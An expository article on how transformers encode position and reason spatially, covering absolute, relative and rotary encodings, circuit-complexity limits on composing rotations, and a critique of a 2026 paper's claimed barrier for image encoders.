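# Spatial reasoning in transformers and the limits of its generalisation

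## How a transformer is told where things are

A transformer is a neural network that compares every part of its input with every other part and updates each one based on the rest. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Nearly all large language models and many image-processing systems now use it.

Spatial reasoning means working out how things lie with respect to one another, such as which square of a board is below another, whether a path joins two rooms, or how a shape looks after a quarter turn. Transformers are an odd fit for it because attention, their core operation, compares inputs without regard to their positions. Designers have to add position as a separate signal, and the method they choose determines which spatial facts are built in and which the network has to learn from examples. Some methods make certain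 facts impossible to learn, at least in one simple case worked through below.

### Tokens, attention and layers

A transformer takes its input as tokens. In text a token is a word or a piece of one. In a puzzle grid it can be a single cell, and in a photograph it is usually a square patch, often 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length $d$ (512 in the original transformer), so two cells of the same colour start out with the same vector.

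Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. The network multiplies the vector of token $i$ by three matrices of learned weights and so obtains three new vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. For each pair of tokens it takes the dot product of one token's query with the other's key (multiply entry by entry, then add up), which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax function turns these scores into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. The output for token $i$ is the average of all the values under those weights:

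$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad o_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

For all tokens at once, this is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$, where $d_k$ is the length of a query or key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores small. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would leave the softmax with almost no gradient, the signal that training relies on.

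A layer runs several of these attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original design had eight heads per layer. The layer adds their combined result to the token's old vector, and then a small feed-forward network processes each token separately with the same weights. The original transformer used six such layers to process the source sentence and six more to produce the translation. Models that generate text usually add a causal mask, which sets the attention weights of all later tokens to zero, so information flows only forwards.

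Suppose a cell in a grid has to copy the colour of the cell on its left. One attention head could do this if its score for the left neighbour were far higher than its scores for the other cells. But nothing described so far distinguishes the left neighbour from any other cell of the same colour.

### Why the input starts out as a set

In the formula above, the indices $i$ and $j$ are only labels. Swapping two tokens moves their queries, keys and values with them, so each token receives the same average as before, at its new place. This property is called permutation equivariance. A 3 by 3 board with one red cell in the corner and a board with the red cell in the centre contain the same nine tokens, so a network without a position signal computes the same vector for the red cell in both. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (2019) includes a proof that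 adding a trainable vector for each position is enough to remove this restriction.

In *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations*, Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani (2018) trained an English-to-German translation model with and without position information. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 25.8 with position information and 12.5 without.

The one exception, which matters for language models, is a causal mask. It breaks the symmetry because the $t$-th token receives information only from the first $t$ tokens. If an attention head spreads its weight evenly over them, a special start token gets a share of $1/t$, from which the network can recover $t$. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) proves that a single layer can recover every token's position in a masked network with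 a start token and no position signal.

### Absolute, relative and rotary encodings

A positional encoding is any signal that supplies the missing information. The absolute kind adds a vector $p_i$, which depends only on the place $i$, to the token's own vector before the first layer. Vaswani and colleagues built it from sines and cosines:

$$p_{i,2t}=\sin\!\left(\frac{i}{10000^{2t/d}}\right),\qquad p_{i,2t+1}=\cos\!\left(\frac{i}{10000^{2t/d}}\right)$$

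Each sine and cosine pair behaves like the hand of a clock. The fastest hand goes round once in about six tokens, the slowest once in about 63,000. Vaswani and colleagues chose this form because moving by a fixed number of positions is a linear operation on $p_i$, which they hoped would make it easy to learn attention by distance. They also tried a table with one trainable vector per position, and translation quality was nearly identical. But if training ends at position 100, the table has no vector for position 101.

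Relative encodings leave the tokens unchanged and use the offset $j-i$ when comparing tokens $i$ and $j$. Shaw and colleagues added a learned vector for the offset to each key, giving the score $q_i\cdot(k_j+a_{j-i})/\sqrt{d_k}$. All offsets beyond a chosen limit share one vector, which lets the network run on sequences longer than any in training. They also added offset vectors to the values, but removing these did not reduce translation quality, and most later designs left them out. The language model T5 simplified the method to a single learned number per offset, $q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}+b_{j-i}$.

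Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed the rotary encoding. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. At place $m$ it turns the arrow through the angle $m\theta$. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If the query's arrow pointed in direction $\varphi$ before the turn and the key's in direction $\psi$, the score after turning is

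$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big(\varphi-\psi+(m-n)\theta\big)$$

The result depends only on the difference between the positions $m$ and $n$, although the network rotated each token using only its own position. Each pair of numbers rotates at its own speed, $\theta_t=10000^{-2(t-1)/d}$ for $t=1,\dots,d/2$. Fast pairs separate neighbouring tokens, and slow pairs separate tokens that are far apart. The values are not rotated.

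### A grid read row by row

All these formulas assume that the input is a line. The simplest way to feed a grid to a transformer is to read it row by row. In a grid of 10 rows and 10 columns, both numbered from 0, the cell in row $r$ and column $c$ becomes token $10r+c$. The cell to its right is 1 token later, and the cell below it is 10 tokens later.

Nothing in the encoding marks 10 as special, so the network has to learn from examples that "below" means "10 tokens later", and this rule holds only on a grid 10 cells wide. On a grid 12 cells wide, the cell below is 12 tokens later. An attention head that still favours an offset of 10 attends to a cell one row down and two columns to the left or, from the first two columns, to a cell further along the same row. An offset of 1 doesn't always mean "right" either. Of the 99 pairs of tokens that are 1 apart, 9 straddle the end of a row, such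 as token 9 at the right edge of the top row and token 10 at the left edge of the next. A learned absolute table is worse in one respect, since nothing in its design connects the pair (0, 10) with the pair (1, 11). The network has to learn each of the 90 vertical neighbour pairs separately until training finds what they have in common.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) used this set-up as their baseline for coloured-grid puzzles in *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers*. The baseline takes the cells in reading order and has one learned vector for each position in the sequence, while grid size can vary between instances of the same puzzle.

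### Encodings with rows and columns

Giving each token two coordinates fixes this problem. For absolute position encodings, Li and colleagues used half the vector for the sines and cosines of $x$ and the other half for those of $y$. A step down then changes only the $y$ half, by one position, whatever the grid's width.

Heo, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer*, set out the other two-dimensional forms. A relative encoding becomes a table of learned numbers with one entry for each pair of offsets $(\Delta x,\Delta y)$. On the 10 by 10 grid each offset runs from −9 to 9, which makes 361 entries, and the entry for "one down" serves all 90 vertical pairs at once. The usual rotary form is "axial": half of the arrows turn with the column and half with the row,

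$$\text{angle}=\theta_t\,x \ \text{ for one half},\qquad \text{angle}=\theta_t\,y \ \text{ for the other.}$$

For given queries and keys, axial rotary encoding produces a score of the form $f(\Delta x)+g(\Delta y)$, which cannot single out a diagonal. To do so, a head would have to favour the offsets (0, 0) and (1, 1) over (0, 1) and (1, 0). But the scores of each pair add up to $f(0)+f(1)+g(0)+g(1)$, so no choice of $f$ and $g$ can make both favoured scores higher than both disfavoured ones. Heo and colleagues therefore let each arrow turn through $\theta^x_t x+\theta^y_t y$, with both speeds learned. When they rebuilt an image of a sharp point from the available frequencies, the axial version left streaks along the rows and columns, while the mixed version gave a cleaner spot. *A Circular Argument* (2025) describes the same grid-like pattern in the attention of axial models.

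### What models use in 2026

Rotary encoding is the predominant method, according to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026). *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls it the dominant choice in modern language models and attributes this to better generalisation to new lengths, though the tests of longer inputs below support that claim less than its reputation suggests. Designers still vary the details. *NeoMME* (2026), a model for text and images, uses a scheme from Qwen3-Next that rotates only a quarter of each query and key in some layers. Arcee AI's Trinity Large uses no positional encoding in its global attention layers, according to Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026).

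Models that take both text and pictures mostly use a multimodal version of rotary encoding. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) gives the standard form: each token has a time, a height and a width coordinate, and each coordinate rotates its own part of the token's query and key vectors. An image patch's height and width coordinates come from its row and column. A text token has the same number for all three coordinates. In NeoMME, which has two axes, the $i$-th text token sits at $(i,i)$, while the patch in row $r$ and column $c$ sits at $(b+2+r,\;b+2+c)$, where $b$ is the image's starting offset. *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that current variants differ mainly in which rotation speeds they assign to each axis and how they lay out the coordinates.

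Google's Gemma 4 combines learned tables for $x$ and $y$ with rotary encoding in its image encoder, according to Keras' *Gemma4VisionEncoder model* documentation. The 12B version has no image encoder. Grootendorst explains in *A Visual Guide to Gemma 4 12B* that it adds learned $x$ and $y$ vectors to the image patches before they enter the language model, because the language model treats its input as a one-dimensional sequence.

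The row-by-row problem therefore remains for grids written as text. These models receive row and column positions for a maze given as a picture, but the same maze typed out in characters gets text positions, $(i,i)$, so the network again has to work out how many tokens ahead the cell below is.

### A blank grid

Relative and rotary encodings share a weakness that two coordinates do not cure. Take a grid of 100 identical blank cells. Every token has the same vector, so every value $v_j$ is the same vector $v$. An encoding that enters only through the attention weights can change the weights as much as it likes, but they still add up to 1:

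$$o_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v = v\sum_j\alpha_{ij}=v$$

A weighted average of equal values is that same value, so attention gives every cell the same output. The feed-forward network applies the same function to each cell, so the next layer also starts from 100 identical tokens. The corner and the centre therefore have the same output no matter how many layers the network has.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) turned this observation into a theorem in *Your Transformer May Not be as Powerful as You Expect*. Their target output is $2M$ at the first token and 0 everywhere else, where $M$ can be any number. If all $n$ tokens are identical, the network must give the same output $c$ at each of them, and even the best $c$ leaves an error of $2M\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$. With 100 tokens the error is about $1.99M$, and adding width or depth doesn't reduce it. The same argument applies to rotary encoding because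 it leaves the values unrotated. It doesn't apply to absolute encodings, which make the tokens differ from the outset. Nor does it apply to Shaw's original form, which includes offset vectors in the values, because a cell in the top left corner has no neighbours above or to the left, so its average of offset vectors differs from that of a central cell.

Luo and colleagues trained small three-layer networks to output the position of each token in random sequences of 128 tokens. With no position encoding, or with T5's relative encoding, token accuracy stayed below 60%. Accuracy reached 100% when they multiplied each attention weight, after the softmax, by a learned factor that depends on the offset between tokens, so that the weights no longer had to add up to 1.

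Any mark at the edge also breaks the tie. If one border token differs from the blanks, a head can weight it by distance, so each cell's average depends on how far away the border is. The start token in the masked networks above is such a mark. Language models are rarely given an input without any such mark, since a prompt has a beginning, words around the grid and line breaks within it. In grid puzzles, Li and colleagues added explicit border tokens because finding the edge by counting is unreliable. The theorem is best taken to mean that, with these encodings, a network's knowledge of edges comes from the contents of the input, so a network that has to locate a corner must infer its position from them.

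### Spatial relations and five kinds of generalisation

A spatial relation describes how things are positioned relative to one another or to the frame around them, regardless of what the things are. "Directly below" depends only on the offset, so an encoding with rows and columns suits it well. Other relations can't be described by an offset alone. Whether two cells are connected depends on all the cells between them. A clockwise quarter turn of the 10 by 10 grid sends row $r$, column $c$ to row $c$, column $9-r$, so each cell moves by a different amount and no single offset describes the turn. Whether one object in a room is left of another depends on which way the observer faces.

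A network generalises spatially when it answers correctly in situations that were not in its training. These situations can differ from training in at least five ways, and success with one kind of difference is weak evidence of success with the others.

Sometimes the grid size stays the same, but a pattern appears in a part of the grid where it never appeared in training. Relative and rotary encodings help directly, because a rule about offsets is the same everywhere except near the edges. With absolute encodings, the network has to learn that the rule does not depend on position.

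**Larger sizes.** Inputs larger than those in training also bring position signals the model has not seen. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) traces failures on longer sequences to encodings outside the range seen in training, and proposes drawing training positions at random from a much longer range. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models of about 107 million weights on ten tasks such as copying, adding and sorting, in most cases on problems of length up to 20, and tested them on lengths up to 40. Nearly all the models were close to perfect within the training range. Beyond it, rotary and sinusoidal encodings did poorly, T5's relative encoding did better, and models with no encoding did as well as T5's or better.

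Rotary encoding has done better on images. Heo and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on pictures 224 pixels wide and tested it at 512. Its accuracy in naming the object fell from 80.4% to 75.4% with a learned absolute encoding, but only from 80.9% to 79.1% with mixed rotary encoding. Naming an object in an enlarged picture requires much less than applying a spatial rule to a larger grid, so the two results do not really conflict.

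A test task can require more steps than the training tasks did, even on the same grid. It might involve ten moves where training had at most four, or a path with more turns. No positional encoding supplies the extra steps. They must come from depth (the number of layers) or from a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before it answers.

When the observer moves or turns in an unchanged scene, the relations among the objects stay the same but the coordinates of every patch change. Shi, Birsak and colleagues (2026) found in *Geometry without Position?* that, inside trained vision models, agreement between two views depends mainly on whether their position signals match.

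The same grid can be given as a picture, rows of characters, a list of coordinates or sentences. Even small changes of layout change the offset in tokens between neighbouring cells. If every character is its own token, a row of ten cells and a line break puts "below" 11 tokens away. With a space between the cells, "below" is 20 tokens away and "right" is 2. In a list of entries such as "row 3, column 4, red", the distance between tokens has no spatial meaning, and the network has to get the geometry from the numerals. A model can therefore have a correct rule for "below" in one layout and none in another. Widening a grid that is read row by row can cause the same problem without any change of format, because it changes the offset for "below" even between cells that were already there.

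## Proofs about adding up moves and combining rotations

A transformer passes a list of moves through its fixed number of layers once before it answers, however long the list is. Circuit complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how far a calculation can run in parallel, can be used to work out which problems such a network can solve at every length. For spatial problems, this depends on the algebra of the moves. A transformer of fixed depth can in principle add up any number of steps and quarter turns on a plane, but most theorists believe that it cannot combine arbitrarily many rotations of an icosahedron, the solid with twenty triangular faces.

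### Threshold circuits of constant depth

A circuit is a network of gates without loops, in which each gate takes some bits and outputs one bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is also the time it needs if gates run in parallel wherever possible. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so theorists study families with one circuit for each input length $n$, and ask how size and depth grow with $n$.

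A threshold gate outputs 1 when at least a fixed number of its inputs are 1. With a threshold of 4, it outputs 1 on 110011 and 0 on 110010. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with the same depth for every input length $n$ and a size that grows no faster than some power of $n$. Circuits with the same limits on depth and size but only AND, OR and NOT gates define the smaller class AC⁰. TC⁰ is larger because threshold gates can count, while AC⁰ circuits cannot compute whether most of their inputs are 1. Threshold circuits can add up or multiply $n$ numbers in constant depth.

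Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that transformers of fixed depth fall inside TC⁰. They assumed that each token's vector fits into $c\log n$ bits for some constant $c$, which holds for ordinary 16-bit or 32-bit numbers because their length does not grow with the input at all. The proof turns the network into a circuit piece by piece. A function of $c\log_2 n$ bits has only $2^{c\log_2 n}=n^c$ possible inputs, so a circuit of depth 3 can hold the complete table of its answers. Such tables replace the attention score of each pair of tokens and the feed-forward network. For realistic vectors they would be absurdly large, but their size is still a power of $n$. What remains is the weighted average, which adds up $n$ numbers. If the adding circuit has depth $d_\oplus$, a transformer with $d$ layers becomes a threshold circuit of depth

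$$3+(9+2d_\oplus)\,d$$

and $n$ does not appear in this formula.

*Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) shows that transformers stay within TC⁰ even at levels of precision far beyond practical use. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), transformers whose precision stays constant as the input grows can compute only functions in AC⁰, because an even average over $n$ tokens needs weights as small as $1/n$, which constant precision cannot represent. With $\log n$ bits of precision, and vectors that may lengthen with the input, transformers can solve every problem in TC⁰.

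Rotary encoding does not change this result. *Circuit Complexity Bounds for RoPE-based Transformer Architecture* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses each operation in the encoding. The encoding adds sines, cosines and another matrix multiplication to each attention layer. Threshold circuits compute all of these in constant depth, so each layer needs a few more levels of gates and the total depth still does not depend on $n$. The same is true of the versions with row and column coordinates, because their angles are just as easy to compute. The choice of encoding can decide which spatial rules a network learns easily, as the previous section described, but it does not let the network compute functions outside TC⁰.

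### A walk on the plane

A walker starts at (0, 0) facing north and follows the instructions F L F F R F, where F is one step forward and L and R are quarter turns left and right on the spot. The walker steps to (0, 1), turns west, takes two steps to (−2, 1), turns north again and steps to (−2, 2).

Each step depends on all the turns before it, but the final position can be calculated without working through the steps in order. The heading at any point is the number of right turns so far minus the number of left turns, modulo 4, where 0 is north, 1 is east, 2 is south and 3 is west. The heading of each F determines a fixed pair of numbers, and the final position is the sum of these pairs.

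| Move | Right turns minus left turns | Heading | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | north | (0, 1) |
| L | −1 | west | none |
| F | −1 | west | (−1, 0) |
| F | −1 | west | (−1, 0) |
| R | 0 | north | none |
| F | 0 | north | (0, 1) |
| Sum | | | (−2, 2) |

A transformer with a causal mask could compute the heading and position in two layers. In the first, a head spreads its weight evenly over the moves so far, with value +1 for R, −1 for L and 0 for F. At the $t$-th move, this average is the net number of turns divided by $t$. The network can recover $t$, as the previous section explained, so its feed-forward part can convert the net number of turns into a heading and the heading into a step. In the second layer, another head averages the steps in the same way. Two rounds of counting are enough for a walk of any length, so the heading and position are both in TC⁰.

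Walls make the problem harder, because a blocked move should not count. If a walker starts on the leftmost of four squares in a row and is told to go right four times and then left once, the wall blocks the fourth move and the walker ends on square 3. Simply adding up the moves would give square 4. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that a transformer of depth 2 can still solve this for walks of any length, on a line with any number of squares. The construction finds the most recent moment when the walker stood at either end of the line and adds up only the moves since then. In the example, the walker is at square 4 after the fourth instruction, and the one remaining move to the left gives square 3. Depth 2 requires a small addition to the standard design, called max-pooling, and the feed-forward network has to widen in proportion to the length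 of the walk. A rectangular board with compass moves is equivalent to two such lines, one for east–west moves and one for north–south moves.

Liu and colleagues call solutions of this kind shortcuts, because they use far fewer layers than there are moves. They trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on sequences of 100 symbols for 19 such tasks, including the walker on a line. For every task, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. In networks that had learned the line task, they found some attention heads that sum evenly over the past and others that attend to the last contact with the left or right end, much as in the proof.

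The shortcuts broke down outside the training distribution. Liu and colleagues showed this most clearly with parity, the task of saying whether a sequence contains an even or odd number of ones. A network can count the ones and then look up whether that number is even, but it has only learned the answers for counts that appeared in training. Accuracy dropped when the proportion of ones moved away from the 50% used in training, and the errors occurred on counts that were rare in training. It also dropped sharply on longer sequences. Randomly shifting the positions during training, so that the training data covered all the positions used in the test, reduced this drop but did not eliminate it. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, had perfect accuracy throughout.

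Tracking the walker's heading has the same weakness, except that it depends on the remainder after division by 4 instead of 2. In random walks of 100 moves, with F, L and R equally likely, the net number of turns has a standard deviation of about 8. A walk with 40 right turns and no left turns would therefore produce a count that practically never appeared in training. So the proof that a two-layer solution exists does not guarantee that training will find a version that works for unusual or longer walks.

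### Combining rotations

The walk was easy because its parts reduce to sums, which do not depend on order. Rotations in three dimensions do, so a book tipped forwards and then turned to the left ends up in a different orientation than if it is turned first.

A group is a set of moves in which any two can be combined into one and every move can be undone. The rotations that leave a cube filling the same space form a group of 24, all of which can be made by combining quarter turns about the three axes. The word problem for a group is to decide whether a given list of its moves, carried out in order, leaves everything as it was. For a finite group, finding the single move equivalent to the list is equally hard, up to a constant.

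Mathematicians use commutators to measure how much the order of moves matters. The commutator of two moves $g$ and $h$ is the result of doing $g$, doing $h$, undoing $g$ and then undoing $h$. If the order of $g$ and $h$ makes no difference, the commutator changes nothing. The moves that commutators can produce, alone or combined, form a group, often smaller than the original. The commutators of that group produce another group in the same way, and so on. If this process reaches a group whose only member is "do nothing", the original group is solvable.

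The walker's moves pass this test in two rounds, matching the two rounds of counting above. The turns cancel in any commutator, leaving only shifts of the plane, and the order of shifts doesn't matter. The 24 rotations of the cube are also solvable, because they shrink to 12, then to 4 (the half turns about the three axes, and doing nothing), then to 1. The 60 rotations of an icosahedron form the smallest non-solvable group. Their commutators generate all 60 again, however often one repeats the step.

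For any finite solvable group, a threshold circuit of constant depth can combine an arbitrarily long list of elements. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) credits this 1992 theorem to Mix Barrington and colleagues. Each round of shrinking takes a fixed amount of depth, and the number of rounds depends only on the group. A transformer of fixed depth can therefore follow any number of quarter turns of a cube, although their order matters. Liu and colleagues proved a version for transformers, in which the depth does not grow with the length of the list but the width can grow exponentially with the number of states. For the walker on the plane, whose group is infinite, counting is also necessary. Word problems of this type are among the hardest in TC⁰, according to *The power word problem* (2019), so AC⁰ circuits cannot solve them.

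A circuit can also combine the icosahedron's rotations if its depth can grow with the length of the list. Replacing each pair of neighbours with its product, looked up in a 60 × 60 table, halves the list. Repeating this reduces a thousand rotations to one in ten rounds, and a million in twenty. The problem is therefore in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth is proportional to $\log n$ and whose gates have only a few inputs each. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Liu and colleagues showed that transformers can use the same halving method with a number of layers proportional to $\log n$.

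David Barrington proved in 1986 that for non-solvable groups the word problem is as hard as anything in NC¹. His proof builds logic gates out of moves, with "do nothing" standing for false and a chosen move standing for true. The commutator of two such moves is "do nothing" whenever either of them is, and with a suitable choice it is a move other than "do nothing" when both stand for true, which gives an AND gate. Undoing the chosen move at the end gives a NOT gate. Nesting commutators builds a whole circuit, and each level makes the list of moves four times as long. A circuit of depth $c\log_2 n$ becomes a list of about $4^{c\log_2 n}=n^{2c}$ moves, which is a power of $n$. This construction fails in a solvable group, because after a fixed number of levels every nested commutator is "do nothing". *Groups with ALOGTIME-hard word problems and PSPACE-complete compressed word problems* (2019)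 extends the proof to many infinite groups.

If a transformer of fixed depth could combine icosahedral rotations at every length, then TC⁰, the class of problems that constant-depth threshold circuits can solve, would equal NC¹. Liu and colleagues stated this as a theorem. Most theorists expect the two classes to differ, but in August 2026 that was still a conjecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta listed as open even the weaker question of whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The conjecture's status may have changed since August, because proofs of this general kind have started to arrive quickly. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, in November 2026.

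Even if the conjecture is true, the bound applies to lists that grow without limit, so it does not determine whether a network with 12 or more layers can combine 20 or 100 rotations. Merrill and Sabharwal warned that their limits are of this sort and that transformers may easily solve hard problems when $n$ is small. The 19 tasks of Liu and colleagues included two non-solvable groups: the 60 icosahedral rotations and the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Shallow transformers scored above 99% on both at length 100.

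### A proposed barrier for image encoders

An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into a vector for other systems to use. In *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* (ICML 2026), Lyu, Liu and Yan applied Barrington's theorem to these encoders. They concluded that a vision transformer of fixed depth cannot faithfully represent three-dimensional rotation in a single pass, and called this limit the non-solvable barrier.

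They start from a definition. Write $E(I)$ for the vector that the encoder produces from image $I$, and $g\cdot I$ for the image after rotation $g$ of the object. The embedding is faithful if for every rotation there is an invertible matrix $\rho(g)$, different for different rotations, such that

$$E(g\cdot I)=\rho(g)\,E(I)$$

for every image. Rotating the object then always has the same linear effect on the vector. The argument continues as follows. Apply rotations $g_1,\dots,g_N$ to an object one after another and show the encoder the final image $I_N$. Its output must equal $\rho(g_N)\cdots\rho(g_1)E(I_0)$. From this product one can read off the combined rotation, which solves the word problem. The word problem for a non-solvable group needs more than constant depth if TC⁰ differs from NC¹, and the encoder has constant depth. Hence no such encoder exists.

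The gap in the proof concerns the encoder's input. To prove that task B is at least as hard as task A, one needs an easy calculation that turns every instance of A into an instance of B. Here an instance of A is a list of $N$ rotations, and an instance of B is the picture $I_N$. Getting from the list to the picture means combining the rotations, which is the hard part. Lyu and colleagues note in their proof that the encoder "only observes the final physical state". By then the physical object, or the graphics program, has already combined the rotations. An object that reached its pose in one rotation gives the same picture as one that reached the same pose in a thousand, so $N$ is not a property of the encoder's input.

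A simple case shows that the proof cannot be right as it stands. Suppose the input is a list of the 3D coordinates of an object's corners instead of a picture, and the "encoder" returns the list unchanged. Rotating the object multiplies each point by the rotation matrix, so the equation above holds exactly. Nothing in the proof relies on the input being a picture, so the same steps would show that returning a list unchanged is as hard as the hardest problems in NC¹.

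Pictures add the problem of recognising the pose, but that does not depend on $N$ either. For an asymmetric object with 60 possible poses, an encoder could compare the picture with 60 stored ones in constant depth and output the nine entries of the matching rotation matrix. A further rotation multiplies that matrix, which is a linear operation on the nine entries, and this satisfies the definition. For arbitrary angles the encoder would have to estimate the pose, and its accuracy would depend on the resolution, the object and the training.

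Appendix A.1 of the paper does not answer this objection, because it analyses a different task from the one in the theorem, where the encoder receives a single picture. The appendix shows that, for asymmetric objects, no two rotations give the same picture, so the pictures inherit the structure of the rotations. It then considers a system that has to predict the final image from the starting image $I_0$ and the sequence $g_1,\dots,g_N$. Barrington's theorem applies to this system because it receives the rotations uncombined. The appendix therefore supports the narrower claim that, if TC⁰ differs from NC¹, a fixed-depth network that has to predict the result of ever longer lists of rotations will fail at some length.

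The paper also makes a smaller mistake, which can be repaired. Lyu and colleagues wrongly state that the rotations produced by 30° turns about three axes contain a copy of the icosahedral group. Such a copy would include a 72° rotation, and the diagonal entries of its matrix add up to $(1+\sqrt5)/2$. The matrices of the 30° turns contain only fractions and $\sqrt3$, and multiplying them never produces $\sqrt5$. The 30° turns do generate infinitely many rotations, though, including pairs that cancel only when a rotation is immediately undone. *The power word problem* reports a theorem by Robinson that the word problem for such a pair is also at least as hard as every problem in NC¹. The hardness result therefore still holds for systems that receive the list of turns.

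### What the experiment measured

Lyu and colleagues tested their idea on seven scanned objects, each rendered as a grey picture of 224 by 224 pixels. They used three sets of six moves: shifts of 20 pixels; shifts together with rotations in the picture plane; and 30° rotations about the three axes of space. They left the trained encoders unchanged and used single moves to fit one linear map for each move, which predicted the vector after the move from the vector before it. They then applied the maps one after another along sequences of up to 20 moves and compared the result with the encoder's actual vector for the final picture.

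The error on 3D rotation was 5.73 to 17.72 times the error on shifts, depending on the encoder. Raw errors are hard to compare between encoders, so each error was also divided by the error of always guessing the average vector. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than guessing the average.

| Encoder | Moves | Shifts | Shifts and in-plane rotations | 3D rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 5 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
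| ViT-Base | 20 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| DINOv2-Base | 5 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| DINOv2-Base | 20 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-50 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| ResNet-50 | 20 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.84 |

ViT and DINOv2 are vision transformers, the first trained to name objects and the second without labels. ResNet, an older convolutional network that combines neighbouring pixels and has no attention, degraded in much the same way. This does not contradict the theory, because ResNet's depth is also fixed, but it shows that the problem is not limited to transformers. Larger models helped little. The largest DINOv2, with 40 layers, reached 0.71 after 20 rotations, while the smallest, with 12 layers, reached 0.75.

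These figures fit a poor linear map for single rotations better than they fit the complexity barrier, which Lyu and colleagues take them to show, because most of the loss is there before any rotations need combining. For DINOv2-Base, Lyu and colleagues measured how well a linear map predicts the effect of a single move, using $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than the average. Ordinary linear regression reached 0.79 for a shift of 10 pixels but only 0.32 for one 30° rotation about the vertical axis. Procrustes analysis, which allows only linear maps that keep all lengths and angles and which they regard as the stricter test, gave 0.51 for the shift and −0.03 for the rotation. The bound does not apply to a single rotation, which needs no combining. If the map for one move is this poor, applying it 20 times will give poor results whatever the group.

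Other results in the paper support this. Rotations about the vertical axis alone can be combined in any order, yet the fit was bad. Rotations in the picture plane have the same algebra and did better, at 0.45 for regression and 0.31 for Procrustes. Unlike those rotations, a turn about the vertical axis hides some of the surface and brings new surface into view. A diagonal shift of 30 pixels also got a negative Procrustes score, −0.06, though shifts are the easiest case in the theory. In their appendix, the authors attribute the failure of larger models to the training objectives, not to a lack of capacity.

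Limited depth probably doesn't explain the poor results at these lengths, since combining twenty rotations in pairs takes five rounds and the encoders have at least 12 layers. A cleaner test of whether the algebra matters would compare the 24 rotations of a cube with the 60 of an icosahedron, because both involve hidden surfaces but only the second group is non-solvable. The benchmark is still useful evidence that common image encoders represent three-dimensional pose poorly in linear form.

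### What a chain of thought adds

A language model that writes out intermediate steps passes each new token back through the network, so the total depth of the calculation grows with the length of the chain. To combine a list of rotations, the model can write down the combined result after each one. Each step then needs only the previous result, the next rotation and a table of how pairs of rotations combine, and the list can be of any length. This works for every finite group, solvable or not.

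The power a chain of thought adds depends on its length, and Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the theorems. A chain of about $\log n$ tokens leaves the model inside TC⁰, because with a fixed vocabulary there are only polynomially many such chains and a circuit can try them all in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that with a number of tokens proportional to $n$, transformers can simulate any process with a fixed, finite number of states, and so can solve the word problem of every finite group. With polynomially many tokens, they can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, at least in an idealised version of attention that averages over the top-scoring tokens. With no limit on the chain, they can simulate any computer program.

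Lyu and colleagues object that the state in spatial tasks is continuous, so small errors grow like $(1+\varepsilon)^N$ over $N$ steps. This is a fair concern for a learned map that stretches some directions. But an exact rotation preserves distances, so errors in the state add up rather than multiply. If a chain records one of 60 poses at each step, rounding removes the error each time.

The theorems above show that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal cautioned that this does not mean a transformer can learn to use its intermediate steps well. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked what a model can learn from short chains and then continue correctly on longer ones. They used C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs correspond, under an idealised account of training, to solutions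 that carry over to greater lengths. They proved that if the vocabulary is finite and the position signals are standard, every yes-or-no problem whose chain of thought can be written in C-RASP is already in TC⁰. Rotary encoding does not remove this limit either. If TC⁰ differs from NC¹, the theory therefore predicts that a model trained to combine icosahedral rotations on chains up to some length will fail on sufficiently longer ones.

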